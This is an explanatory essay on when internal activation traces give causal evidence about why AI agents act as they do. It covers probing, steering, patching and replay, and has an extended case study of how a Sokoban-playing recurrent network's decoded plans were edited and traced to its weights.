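# Internal state traces as causal evidence about what makes an AI agent act

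## What an internal trace can and cannot show about a mechanism

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts. Examples include a program that moves a character through a maze and a language model (a neural network that produces text piece by piece) working through a coding task with access to a terminal. An episode is one run of an agent on a task, from the first observation to the end.

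Most current agents run on neural networks, which turn an input into an output through many intermediate numbers called activations. Anyone with a copy of the network can record these. An internal trace is a step-by-step record of one or more internal quantities over an episode or a single decision. Researchers collect traces to learn what made an agent act as it did, because watching its behaviour often isn't enough to tell.

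*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) shows that watching an agent can fail to reveal what drives its behavior. The researchers put two trained agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at one end of the crossbar. In the ordinary mazes, the floor (grass or sand) always indicated which side the pill was on, and both agents went to the pill about 99% of the time. When the researchers placed the pill at random, regardless of the floor, one agent still found it 99.6% of the time. The other found it about half the time, because it had learned to follow the floor.

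"This agent follows the floor" is already a causal claim, but it leaves out how the agent works inside. A mechanistic hypothesis is a claim about which internal parts produce a behaviour, and how. Researchers call a set of components and connections a circuit when together they carry out an identifiable computation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way of looking for one. Researchers pick a task, treat the network as a graph, find the part of the graph that matters for the task, then guess what each piece does and test the guess.

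### The agent as a loop

An agent usually carries something forward from step to step, its memory state. Write M for the memory state, O for the observation, A for the action and W for the state of the world. One turn of the loop at step t is then:

- Mₜ = update(Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ): the old memory and the new observation give the new memory.
- Aₜ = policy(Mₜ): the memory state gives the action. (The policy is whatever rule turns the agent's state into an action.)
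- Wₜ₊₁ = world(Wₜ, Aₜ): the action changes the world.
- Oₜ₊₁ = view(Wₜ₊₁): the changed world gives the next observation.

A number called the seed fixes every chance event in a run, so using the same seed again repeats the episode. In a language-model agent, the memory state is mostly the text so far and the activations computed from it, and a typical observation is the output of a command.

A cue at step 1 can affect an action at step 6 by two routes. The agent can remember the cue, or it can act on the cue immediately in a way that changes the environment, then respond to that change later. Déletang and colleagues built a maze to distinguish these routes. A cue at the start of a wide corridor indicated which way to turn at the end, and the agent could see only one tile around itself. One agent had a memory layer and the other had none, yet both ended on the correct side in at least 97%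 of episodes. The agent without memory did this by walking along the wall on the cued side. When the experimenters pushed each agent across to the opposite wall, the one with memory still turned correctly 99.6% of the time. The one without memory did so about 11% of the time for one cue and less than 1% for the other.

A trace alone probably would not have shown this. The memoryless agent sees the wall, so its activations near the junction should vary with the cue almost as reliably as a stored memory would.

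The push across the corridor is an example of a general kind of experiment, which the 2021 paper described early on. An analyst records an episode in a simulator, rewinds to step t, changes one thing (the seed, the internal state, an action or an observation), runs the simulator forward again, and compares the new branch with the old trace. Déletang and colleagues changed only the world and the agent's behaviour in their own tests, but they noted that an analyst can also edit the internal state directly.

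### Reading a state and changing it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen quantity, such as "the cue was left", from activations. It needs labelled examples, so it can find only what researchers thought to look for. It also succeeds on any activations that correlate with the label, whether or not the rest of the network uses them. For this reason, Sharkey and colleagues would use probes only to generate hypotheses.

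A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns, without labels, to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions in activation space, only a few of which are active at a time. Each direction is called a feature. A person or, often, another language model then names each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, and the name is a guess until someone tests it.

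An activation reader is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents readers that answer free-form questions about activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained a pair of models at the AI company Anthropic. A verbalizer describes an activation in words, and a reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that description alone. Training rewards a close match between the rebuilt activation and the original. The descriptions tend to get the theme right but can get details wrong. For example, when the model reads a text about a dynasty, the description may name a king of that dynasty who does not appear in the text.

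These tools do not change the network. The crudest way to change a state is ablation, in which the experimenter removes or blanks a component to see what behaviour disappears. In steering, the experimenter adds a chosen direction to the activations while the network runs, often at several strengths, to see whether the behaviour changes with the strength.

Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those recorded in another. Give a model the words "the capital of France is", paste in activations from "the capital of Italy is", and look for the places where the paste moves the answer from Paris to Rome. (An interchange intervention is a patch that tests whether a part of the network plays the role of a named variable in a proposed algorithm.)

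Reading a model's internal state works best when combined with changing it. When Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the activation reader's description at the line break mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already chosen its rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at that one position. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, so the description had captured part of the plan at best. But the edit shifted the rhyme in the direction expected from the description, an effect that reading alone could not have shown.

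### Three levels of causal claim

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply these levels to research on network internals, using a chat model that refuses some requests as their running example. In the table, x is a prompt, h is the activations at some layer, and y is the response.

| Level | Question | Notation | What a positive answer licenses | What it does not license |
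|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations go together with refusal? | p(y ∣ h) ≠ p(y) | "Refusal is decodable at this layer" | "This layer computes refusal" |
| Intervention | Does overwriting the activations change how often the model refuses? | p(y ∣ do(h = h′)) compared with p(y) | "Changing this layer changes refusal, under the conditions tested" | "This is the refusal mechanism", or "it will work on new kinds of prompt" |
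| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, would other activations have led it to refuse? | y under h ← h′, given the observed run (x₀, h₀, y₀) | "In this run, the change would have caused refusal" | Anything about other prompts |

The term do(h = h′) means that the experimenter sets the activations h to h′, overriding whatever normally determines them. Suppose an earlier layer detects a dangerous topic and separately causes both h and the refusal. Then h will predict refusal very well, but overwriting it will not change whether the model refuses.

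Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next one up, and Joshi and colleagues suspect that researchers in the field often word their claims as if it did. They had language models, with some human checking, grade 186 claims from 50 papers. In roughly half of them, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. The measurement is loose because much of the grading depended on verbs like "encodes", which many researchers use out of habit, but it suggests reading such verbs with caution.

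The counterfactual level matters for agents because people often most want an explanation of a single episode, such as why an agent deleted a particular file. Joshi and colleagues hold that ordinary patching cannot provide one. A proper counterfactual requires inferring which hidden factors shaped the observed run, making the change, and running forward with those factors held fixed, whereas patching only makes the change. Déletang and colleagues are less strict, and say that an analyst with a simulator can reset the episode, make the change and observe what happens.

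If the agent and its environment are both programs and the random seed was saved, no hidden factors remain, and rerunning the episode with an edited internal state shows what that particular edit would have changed. The rerun doesn't show that the edited numbers represent a particular belief. When an agent has acted on live computer systems, an exact rerun isn't possible because nobody can restore the conditions it acted in.

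### Three units that match the turn

In an invented example, an agent sees a cue at step 1, walks down a corridor, and turns left or right at step 6. Someone records three units (single activations) over 100 episodes, half of them with a left cue. Unit m stores the cue, and the policy reads it at the turn. Unit c holds a copy of the cue that nothing in the network reads. Unit a becomes active only after the turn and encodes the direction the agent took.

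| Unit | Carries the direction from | Episodes in which it matches the turn | Turns that change when the experimenter flips it |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | step 1 | 100 of 100 | 100 |
| c | step 1 | 100 of 100 | 0 |
| a | after the turn | 100 of 100 | 0 (the turn is already over) |

A researcher who doesn't know the wiring has three perfect correlations, and a probe on any of the units would score 100%. Timing rules out a, which was still silent at step 6 and so cannot have produced the turn. It can't separate m from c, because both carry the cue from step 1 onwards. More episodes wouldn't help either, because the two units never differ.

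To test whether m or c controls the turn, the experimenter has to make them differ. Flipping m just before the turn, with c unchanged, makes the agent turn the other way in all 100 episodes, while flipping c with m unchanged affects no turns. In Pearl's notation, p(left ∣ m = left) and p(left ∣ c = left) are both 1. But p(left ∣ do(m = left)) is 1, while p(left ∣ do(c = left)) is 0.5, the share of episodes with a left cue.

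So a trace alone can refute a mechanistic hypothesis, because a cause must be present before its effect, but it cannot confirm one.

Even refutation needs care, because the timing rule concerns when a state exists, and a recording may register it late. Déletang and colleagues warn that a cause and its effect can appear in the data at the same moment or even in reverse order. In one of their tests, two agents, blue and red, step left or right together, with one leading and the other usually copying. Observation alone left the probability that blue was the leader at 50%. Forcing red to go left and seeing blue go right raised it to 82%.

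A probe can also miss a quantity that the network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, patching the activations at the objects' positions changed the answer, although probes could barely read the count there. In the final layer, probes read the count easily, but patching had no effect. Failing to find a quantity in a trace therefore counts against a hypothesis only if the trace would have captured the quantity had it been present.

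Units like c do occur in real networks, though seldom in so pure a form. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads truth from the activations of the language model Gemma 2 9B when it is instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They broke the probe's direction down into sparse autoencoder features and sorted these by whether the model's own answer was also sensitive to them. Ablating the features shared by the probe and the model flipped between 13% and 27% of the True/False answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. When the features were chosen on half of the data and tested on the other half, the contrast between shared and probe-only features shrank to about 12% against 8.5%, so the sorting does track which features affect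 the answers, but only loosely.

Many features probably sit somewhere between m and c, contributing to an answer that the model can usually produce without them. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied GPT-2 small, an old and tiny language model, on sentences where it must choose the correct one of two names. Some features responded very strongly to one particular name, and ablating them weakened the model's preference for that name. But with fifteen of them ablated at once, the model was still correct on 98% of prompts.

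*Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) used probes to look for signs, in the state of an agent's network just before an action, that the agent would soon need to recall or compress memory. The paper describes its claims as "predictive rather than causal". That label is right, however early the signal appears, because nobody has yet followed up the trace by editing that state.

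### After an edit, the world responds

In the invented example, m was flipped just before the turn, so nothing could happen in between. Suppose instead that m is flipped at step 2, and that this agent walks along the wall on the side where it is going to turn. After the flip, it crosses to the other wall. Its observations at steps 3, 4 and 5 are then different, and every later entry in the trace differs from the original. At step 6 it turns the other way. The flipped unit may have caused that turn directly, or the different observations along the other wall may have caused it.

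After the edit, we can let the world respond and compare the outcome with the original episode, which measures the edit's total effect. We can also replay the original observations regardless of what the agent now does, so that at step 3 the edited memory combines with the recorded O₃ rather than a new one, and so on to the end. Replay removes any effect that passes through the world and isolates the effect inside the network. If the agent still turns the other way with the old wall in view, the edited memory was enough to change the turn. If it goes back to its original turn, the change depended on the new observations.

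*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) draws the same distinction for systems that keep learning. After changing one training step, a researcher can either hold the later data fixed or let the altered learner collect new data.

Replay can put the network in a situation that could never occur, such as having just stepped left while the view shows what lies to the right, and the network may react to the mismatch. We also cannot find the effect of the world simply by subtracting the internal effect from the total, because the two routes can reinforce or cancel each other.

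Letting the world respond has a different problem, at least for language-model agents. They choose their words partly at random, so restarting an episode from the middle can change the outcome even if nobody edits anything. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed runs, controls for this. It restores the environment to a chosen step, substitutes one action and lets the agent continue. Then it does the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo. It counts only the difference in success between the two sets of runs as the effect of the substitution. The same control would work for an edit to activations.

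Live and replayed effects can differ widely, as *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) shows. The researchers had pairs of language models play ten-round games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, with or without a one-sentence message before each move, and counted how often a player switched its action from one round to the next. In live play, messages cut switching by 73.5 percentage points for Granite 3.3 8B and by 83.2 points for Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers then took recorded games, kept the history fixed, deleted only the partner's latest message, and recomputed the probability of each action. Deleting the message shifted the probabilities by about 13 points for Qwen and had no measurable effect for Granite.

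These figures don't divide the effect exactly, because the replay removed one message and the live comparison removed all of them. Still, an experimenter with only the replay would have concluded that messages hardly affect Granite. Lorè and colleagues think the effect in live play probably builds up over the rounds, through earlier messages and the moves that followed them.

Lorè and colleagues also edited activations during live play. They took the direction that separates Qwen's activations after messages about mutual benefit from those after self-interested messages, and removed it in a late layer each time Qwen chose an action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, switching rose from 6% to 70%. This large total effect shows that play is sensitive to the removal. But they did not remove random directions for comparison, so removing some other direction might have had as large an effect.

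Repeating the removal at every choice made this a sustained edit. A one-off edit changes the state at a single moment, and so tests whether the state at that moment carries forward. If a one-off edit has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the quantity doesn't matter, because a language model draws on its whole context at every step and may recompute what the experimenter erased. A sustained edit blocks that recovery, but it disturbs the network more and cannot show at which step the quantity mattered.

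One-off edits can have surprisingly strong effects. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) found that steering a language model only at the start of its response, often at a single token (a word or piece of a word), kept much of the effect of steering it throughout. The paper gives two possible explanations but could not establish which is right. Steering may put the model into a lasting internal state, or it may change the first words the model writes, which then influence the rest of the response. The same question arose with the flipped unit and the wall, except that here the model's own text takes the place of the wall. Replay could help answer it here too, by steering the model at the first token, feeding it the words it wrote in an unsteered run, and checking whether its next choices still shift.

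## A Sokoban-playing network: plans that were read, overwritten and traced to weights

The invented example with units m, c and a was easy because its designer knew the wiring. Nobody knows a trained network's wiring in advance, and people usually learn little of it afterwards. A small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban is one of the exceptions. Researchers decoded the agent's planned moves from its activations, then overwrote the plan there, and the agent took another route. Later, researchers found many of the weights that compute the planned moves.

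In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The levels in these studies mostly have an 8×8 playing area, four boxes and four targets. The player can push a box but can't pull one, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. One wrong push can make a level unsolvable, and the player may not notice until thirty moves later. This makes the game a popular test of planning.

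Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the network's design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in 2019. The version studied here has three layers and runs through all of them three times before every move. Each run-through is called a tick. Every layer keeps a "cell state" of 32 numbers for each board square and carries it over from tick to tick and from move to move. At each tick, a layer updates a square's numbers mostly from the stored numbers at that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board.

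The network learns by trial and error. It gets a reward for each box on a target, a larger one for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step. It is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no component for predicting how a move will change the board. They also gave it no search procedure.

Even so, it behaves rather like a planner. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DRC network that solves 97.3% of levels it has never seen. Extra computation before the first move also improves performance. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, made a network of the same design stand still for six steps at the start of each level, and its success rate rose by 4.7%.

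One obvious explanation is that the network plans by working out a route, checking it and then following it. Another is that it has learned many rules of thumb, each linking a pattern on the board to a good move, which together look like foresight. Extra time could help in both cases, since a large set of interacting rules might need several ticks to settle.

### Reading the route

Bush and colleagues went about it in three steps. They used probes to look for information that a planner would need, watched how that information developed while the agent waited or played, and then changed it to see whether the agent's behaviour followed. They started by guessing that a planner in this game would keep track of two things for every square:

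- **Agent approach direction:** will the agent step onto this square again before the episode ends, and if so, in which direction will it next do so?
- **Box push direction:** will the agent push a box off this square again, and if so, in which direction will the next one go?

Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers could determine the correct values only after an episode was over, from what the agent had done. A probe that reads these values from the activations at an early step is therefore predicting the agent's later actions.

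The main probes were "1×1" probes, which predict a square's value from only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square. Each probe has just 160 weights, so it has little capacity to work out the answer itself. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes in other levels.

Most squares have the value "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would have high accuracy. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. The probe on the second layer scored at least 0.91 for box pushes in each of the four directions. The probe on the third layer scored between 0.80 and 0.84 for the agent's own moves.

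As a baseline, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw contents of the board. Given one square, it scored zero for three of the push directions and 0.31 for the fourth. This baseline is weak because a single empty floor square contains almost no information about what will happen there. Probes that receive a 3×3 patch of squares give a fairer comparison. They scored about 0.4 for push directions when trained on the board and above 0.93 when trained on second-layer activations, so the network had already done most of the forecasting.

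The network seems to store its plan as something like a map with arrows on it, rather than as an ordered list of moves. Bush and colleagues tested the list idea, a third guess, by training probes on a layer's entire cell state to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These did only a little better than probes on the raw board, although they had 64 times as many weights as the 1×1 probes.

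To see how the map developed, the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and decoded the arrows at every tick. The arrows matched the agent's later behaviour more closely as the ticks went by. Since the board had not changed, the improvement must have come from computation inside the network.

In levels built for the purpose, the arrows often grew outwards from a box and backwards from a target until they met. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box and target. A few ticks later, they led the box along a longer route. In other levels, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target, then led one of them to a different target. When the experimenters added a wall across a decoded route mid-episode, new arrows appeared around it. When they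 removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows changed in only some levels.

Bush and colleagues describe these changes as the agent evaluating its plan and realising that it won't work. But the evidence for that is a set of hand-picked pictures of arrows moving, which show that the plan changed but not what caused the change.

A behavioural test gives some firmer support. The researchers built levels with a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, and another target in the corridor's entrance with a box next to it. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns an immediate reward, but it blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. With a corridor of 2 squares, the agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting. To reach that mark, it needed two extra steps of waiting with 10 squares and three with 14. We would expect this pattern from a process that works back from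 the far end a few squares at a time, more than from a rule of thumb that recognises dangerous corridor entrances.

### Overwriting it

None of this rules out the possibility that the arrows are like unit c in the invented example, a good copy that nothing reads. To test that, Bush and colleagues added the probes' own weights to the cell state:

g′(x, y) = g(x, y) + wₖ

Here g(x, y) is the vector of 32 numbers stored at one square, and wₖ is the probe's weight vector for one value, such as "never" or "left". Adding wₖ to g(x, y) makes the probe read that value more strongly there. The experiment tests whether the rest of the network responds in the same way.

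The experimenters built two sets of 200 levels, each made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. In the first set, the agent can walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one. In the second, three boxes already stand next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth along a short route or a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. At every step, the experimenters added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route. They also added an arrow vector at the start of the long route until the agent had taken the first step or push along it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they did the same with random vectors of similar size.

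| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probes | 94.6% (± 0.5) | 90.1% (± 1.9) | 98.8% (± 0.0) |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% (± 32.7) | 29.8% (± 36.8) | 27.8% (± 37.9) |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% (± 1.4) | 72.7% (± 1.1) | 80.6% (± 2.4) |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% (± 13.9) | 30.9% (± 25.8) | 4.1% (± 5.4) |

The figures are averages over five probes, with standard deviations in brackets.

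The random vectors worked surprisingly often, sending the agent the long way about 30% of the time in five of the six cases. Bush and colleagues don't explain this, but the set-up suggests a reason. Each level has only two routes, and the experimenters repeatedly added the same vector to every square of the short one. Anything that makes those squares unattractive leaves the long route as the only way to finish, so the choice of squares would account for part of the effect, whichever vector they used. Consistent with this, when the researchers left the short route alone and marked only the start of the long one, the trained probes succeeded less often too. The drop was much larger for the agent's route than for the box's.

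The large spread among the random vectors is probably due to chance, since only five were drawn. A random vector will usually point slightly towards "never" or slightly away from it, with equal probability. With an average of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9 points, at least one of the five must have worked in more than two thirds of the levels, while others mostly failed. The small spread among the trained probes is to be expected, because five probes fitted to the same data will end up with nearly the same weights.

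For these reasons, the result for box routes is clear in the third layer (80.6% against 4.1%) but weak in the first (56.2% against 31.5%). It would have helped to test many more random vectors and to try edits that put the wrong arrow on the right square.

Another set of edits made the agent play better. Bush and colleagues built 200 more levels with the corridor trap, none of which the agent could solve without waiting first. They added a single arrow, either for the agent to step into the corridor or for the near box to move out of the way. With the right arrow in the right layer, the agent often solved the level without waiting. In the second layer, the arrow for the agent worked very well, while the arrow for the box did no better than random vectors. General disruption can't easily explain this difference. A disturbance could help by delaying the fatal push, which would give the network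 more time to compute, but random vectors should then have helped just as much.

### The same edit in ordinary levels

Levels with exactly two routes are an easy test. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder one, using difficult levels from a standard collection and a separate DRC network trained for 2 billion steps instead of 250 million. At a given moment, they edited the network's internal state only at the square where the box or the agent stood, then checked whether it moved in the direction they had chosen.

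Edits to box directions worked 49.3% of the time, and edits to the agent's directions only 7.1%. In many of the failed box edits, the chosen push would have led to an obvious dead end. Counting a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked raised the rates to 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent.

The agent's arrows steered it almost perfectly in the two-route levels but hardly at all in ordinary ones. The two tests differ in several ways, including the number of squares edited, but much of the gap probably arises because the network's plan for the boxes also determines some of the agent's moves. When the agent is about to push a box, the plan for that box already fixes where the agent has to go, so a contrary arrow for the agent changes little. When the agent is only walking, its own arrows matter more. The 98.8% figure is good evidence about walking, but not about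 the agent's moves in general.

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that when they stopped enforcing a bad plan, the network usually dropped it soon afterwards and went back to a better one. It could probably rebuild the better plan from the board and the squares they hadn't edited.

The decoded plan also helped explain why the agent sometimes walks in a small circle before it touches any box, even though every step reduces its reward. The researchers suspected that it was giving itself more time to plan. At the start of these circles, the decoded plan was worse than at the same step of other episodes, with an F1 score of 51% against 68%, and it then improved faster than usual.

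To test whether the agent needed the extra time rather than the movement, the researchers stopped it just before it started a circle and made it stand still for the same number of steps. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed, for at least 30 steps, the path it would have taken after the circle. In those levels, the extra time was enough without the walking.

### Plans and thinking time during training

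Bush and colleagues offer further evidence that the network uses its arrows to plan. They saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they trained new probes and measured how well these decoded the arrows. They also counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the copy solved when given five thinking steps. The two measures rose together, and the thinking steps reliably helped only once the arrows had become fairly easy to decode.

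We would expect this if the network used thinking time to improve its arrows, but it is much weaker evidence than an edit, because nobody changed one thing and held the rest fixed. Almost everything about a network improves early in training, so many pairs of measures would rise together. The 50 copies also come from a single training run, so they are closer to one observation than to 50.

Some of the rise in the F1 score could also reflect more regular behaviour as the agent trains. The probes have to predict what the agent will do, and a half-trained agent may behave more erratically than a good one, which would make its behaviour harder to predict from anything, including its activations.

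A network can have a decodable plan without benefiting from thinking time. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, which has no memory and computes everything afresh from the current board. Their probe decoded its future box moves with an F1 score of 84.5%, but thinking time can't help this network because it would just repeat the same computation.

### From arrows to weights

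The evidence so far showed that the network stored arrows and that they affected its moves, but not how the network computed them. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) returned to the network from the 2024 study to look for that computation.

They found that they no longer needed probes. Each layer also has a "hidden state", the output it passes on, with 32 numbers per square. The first number from every square forms one grid, or channel, in the shape of the board, the second forms another, and so on. The researchers inspected all 96 channels, 32 from each of three layers, by eye. Twenty mapped future box pushes, each in a single direction. In a "box right" channel, for example, a square lights up if a box is going to move right from there. Ten channels did the same for the agent's own steps, and 29 mixed several directions. The researchers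 call these 59 the path channels.

Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves and others the moves after that, up to about 50 ahead. This lets the network handle two boxes that have to cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over, and then the second push is transferred to the short-term channel.

The arrows grow because of the weights between these channels. The weights come in small 3×3 grids called kernels, which determine how much each neighbouring square contributes to a square's new value. For one row of squares and the "box right" channel, a much simplified version of the update is:

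R′(x) = f( a·R(x) + b·R(x−1) + c·R(x+1) + s(x) − d·D(x) )

R(x) is the current value of "box right" at square x, counting from left to right, and D(x) is the value of "box down" at the same square. The weights a, b, c and d are positive, and f keeps the result within limits. The term s(x) is the contribution from what is on the board. In the real network several such updates interact, but the main steps are visible here:

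1. **Starting.** Near boxes and targets, s(x) is positive, so short pieces of path appear there.
2. **Extending forwards.** If a box is going to move right from square x−1, it will land on x and may continue from there. The term b·R(x−1) passes the arrow on.
3. **Extending backwards.** If a box has to move right from x+1 to reach a target, it must first get to x+1, and a push to the right from x would bring it there. The term c·R(x+1) adds that arrow.
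4. **Turning.** Other kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker than the straight ones, so a path tends to turn only when it can't go on.
5. **Pruning.** On a wall, s(x) is strongly negative and makes R negative there. The terms that spread positive values along a path now spread the negative one, and the path dies back from its blocked end. A different path can then take over.
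6. **Competing.** The term −d·D(x) lets a strong "down" suppress a weak "right" on the same square, and "right" suppresses "down" in the same way. One direction wins.

The network then copies the box's path into the agent's channels, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box. A few more channels pick out the arrow on the agent's square and turn it into the next move.

Steps 2 and 3 matter for the argument about planning because the kernels encode where a box ends up after a push, which is part of a model of the world. The network learned this from rewards alone.

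### Testing the account

It's easy to find patterns in 96 channels if you look long enough, so the account needs separate tests. Taufeeque and colleagues first removed the path channels' memory by setting the channels' previous values to zero at each step and letting the network recompute them from the current board. This cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, they also tried random sets of 37 path channels, which reduced it by 41.3%.

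This ablation removes only the information a channel carries over from earlier. The network can still use anything it can recompute immediately, so the small loss from ablating the other 37 channels doesn't show that they are unimportant. Some of them determine the next move, and the network can't play without them.

The researchers then edited the channels directly to change the agent's next action. They tried this at 10,000 moments and compared the results with the best-case figures for the probes from 2024.

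| What the experimenters edited | Share of successful edits |
|---|---|
| Channels that give the next move to the output | 99.7% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Box directions, with the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
| Agent directions, with the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

The 99.7% is mostly evidence that those channels sit right before the output, where almost any correct edit would work. The box channels are better evidence about planning, but they steered the agent only slightly better than the old box probe. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had found "a predictive, not causal representation", because the probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. That seems too harsh on the box probe, which steered the agent nearly as well as the channels did. It is a fairer description of the probe for the agent's own moves.

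The researchers tested pruning in one 20×20 level, where a path grew backwards from the target, took a wrong branch and ran into a wall. Negative values then spread back from the wall to the fork, and the path continued along the other branch. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the negative values didn't spread back, and the network drew its path straight through the wall.

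The researchers repeated the test on a larger scale, with 512 levels. They collected moments when an arrow lost more than half its strength in a single step, just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the neighbour positive preserved the arrow in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The researchers point out that negative values in the short-term channels also come from competition between directions, which may explain the lower figure. Because they selected moments that fitted the pattern, the figures don't show what share of the network's changes of course happen this way.

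Two further experiments tested a prediction of this account that would be hard to guess from watching the agent. If paths simply grow until they connect, the network should prefer short routes only because they connect sooner. The researchers wrote two unfinished paths into its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to complete. The network chose the longer one. When they left three squares to complete on the long path and two on the short one, it chose the short one, so it doesn't appear to compare path lengths.

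The other prediction was about the network's failure on simple zig-zag levels larger than 15×15. The network can handle boards larger than the ones it trained on if researchers replace its fixed-size output stage, but on these levels Taufeeque and colleagues saw the arrows fade after 10 to 15 squares, as if the kernels were too weak. When they multiplied all the weights that update the memory by 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well. The results therefore support the diagnosis that the signal fades, but give less support to the idea that the path channels alone are responsible.

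The researchers checked four more networks that they had trained from different random starting points. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and kernels that extend paths in both directions, and most clearly showed the competition between directions, so the mechanism isn't specific to one training run.

Twenty-one channels have no label, and the labels on the others are only a rough guide to the channels' values. When the researchers predicted those values from the contents of the board and the future moves, the predictions had a correlation with the real values of about 66% for the box channels and about 51% for the agent channels. They expected some shortfall because a yes-or-no label can't capture a path that is still growing or one that the network later abandons.

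They also list two behaviours they can't explain. The agent sometimes saves steps by pushing one box part of the way, going to another, and then returning to the first, but their account doesn't explain when it switches. A tiny change, such as moving the agent's starting position by one square, also sometimes changes which plan it follows.

### Is it planning?

Whether the network plans depends partly on the definition of planning, and the studies use different ones. Bush and colleagues say an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish a plan, which is just a sequence of future actions, from a search. They say the network "causally represents" a plan if a simple probe can read it from the activations and changing the activations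 changes the actions to match. A search must generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes, and choose the one with the highest value.

By those standards, they concluded in 2024 that the network had a plan but probably did not search, though they had low confidence in the claim about search. They had looked for a value attached to each candidate plan and found none. The thinking time a level needed also did not track how much work a standard search program had to do on it.

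A year later, a largely overlapping team described the same network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. They could now see the network's weights. They argue that an arrow's strength works somewhat like a value, in that targets raise it, obstacles lower it, these effects spread along the path, and the network selects the strongest arrow.

A sceptic could accept all of these experiments and still object to the word "plan", arguing that the network has learned a very good rule of thumb for growing paths. The network never seems to lay out two complete plans and compare what each would achieve. Activity spreads from square to square by a fixed local rule, and the network usually follows the path that connects first. The supposed value doesn't even include the penalty that training applied to every step.

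I think this objection is right about the mechanism, but the edits and ablations still count heavily against the original rival hypothesis. That hypothesis was that the network reacts to patterns on the board without storing a route, so any decoded route would be a by-product. The network builds a route before it moves, keeps it in memory, drops parts that run into walls, and acts on what is left. This process consists of simple local rules, which is unsurprising because any planning program also consists of simple steps.

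The sceptic has a better point about evaluation, the second part of Bush and colleagues' definition. The weights explain how a path for one box avoids a wall, but the harder part of Sokoban is that boxes get in each other's way, so a good route for one can make the level unsolvable. In the level with the blocked corridor, the arrows changed as if the network had taken this into account, and the corridor tests also suggest that it does. Nobody has yet traced that ability to weights, and it may depend on the same spreading of arrows, on separate rules for recognising dangerous positions, or on both.

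The network was also unusually easy to study because its memory is laid out like the board, so researchers knew where to look for information about each square. Bush and colleagues found similar arrows, and similar effects of editing them, in a ResNet that plays Sokoban, but its activations are also laid out like the board. Even finding where a future move is stored takes more work in a network that mixes information from distant squares more freely, such as the chess-playing network that other researchers have examined for look-ahead.

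## A chess network that looks ahead and sometimes ignores the result

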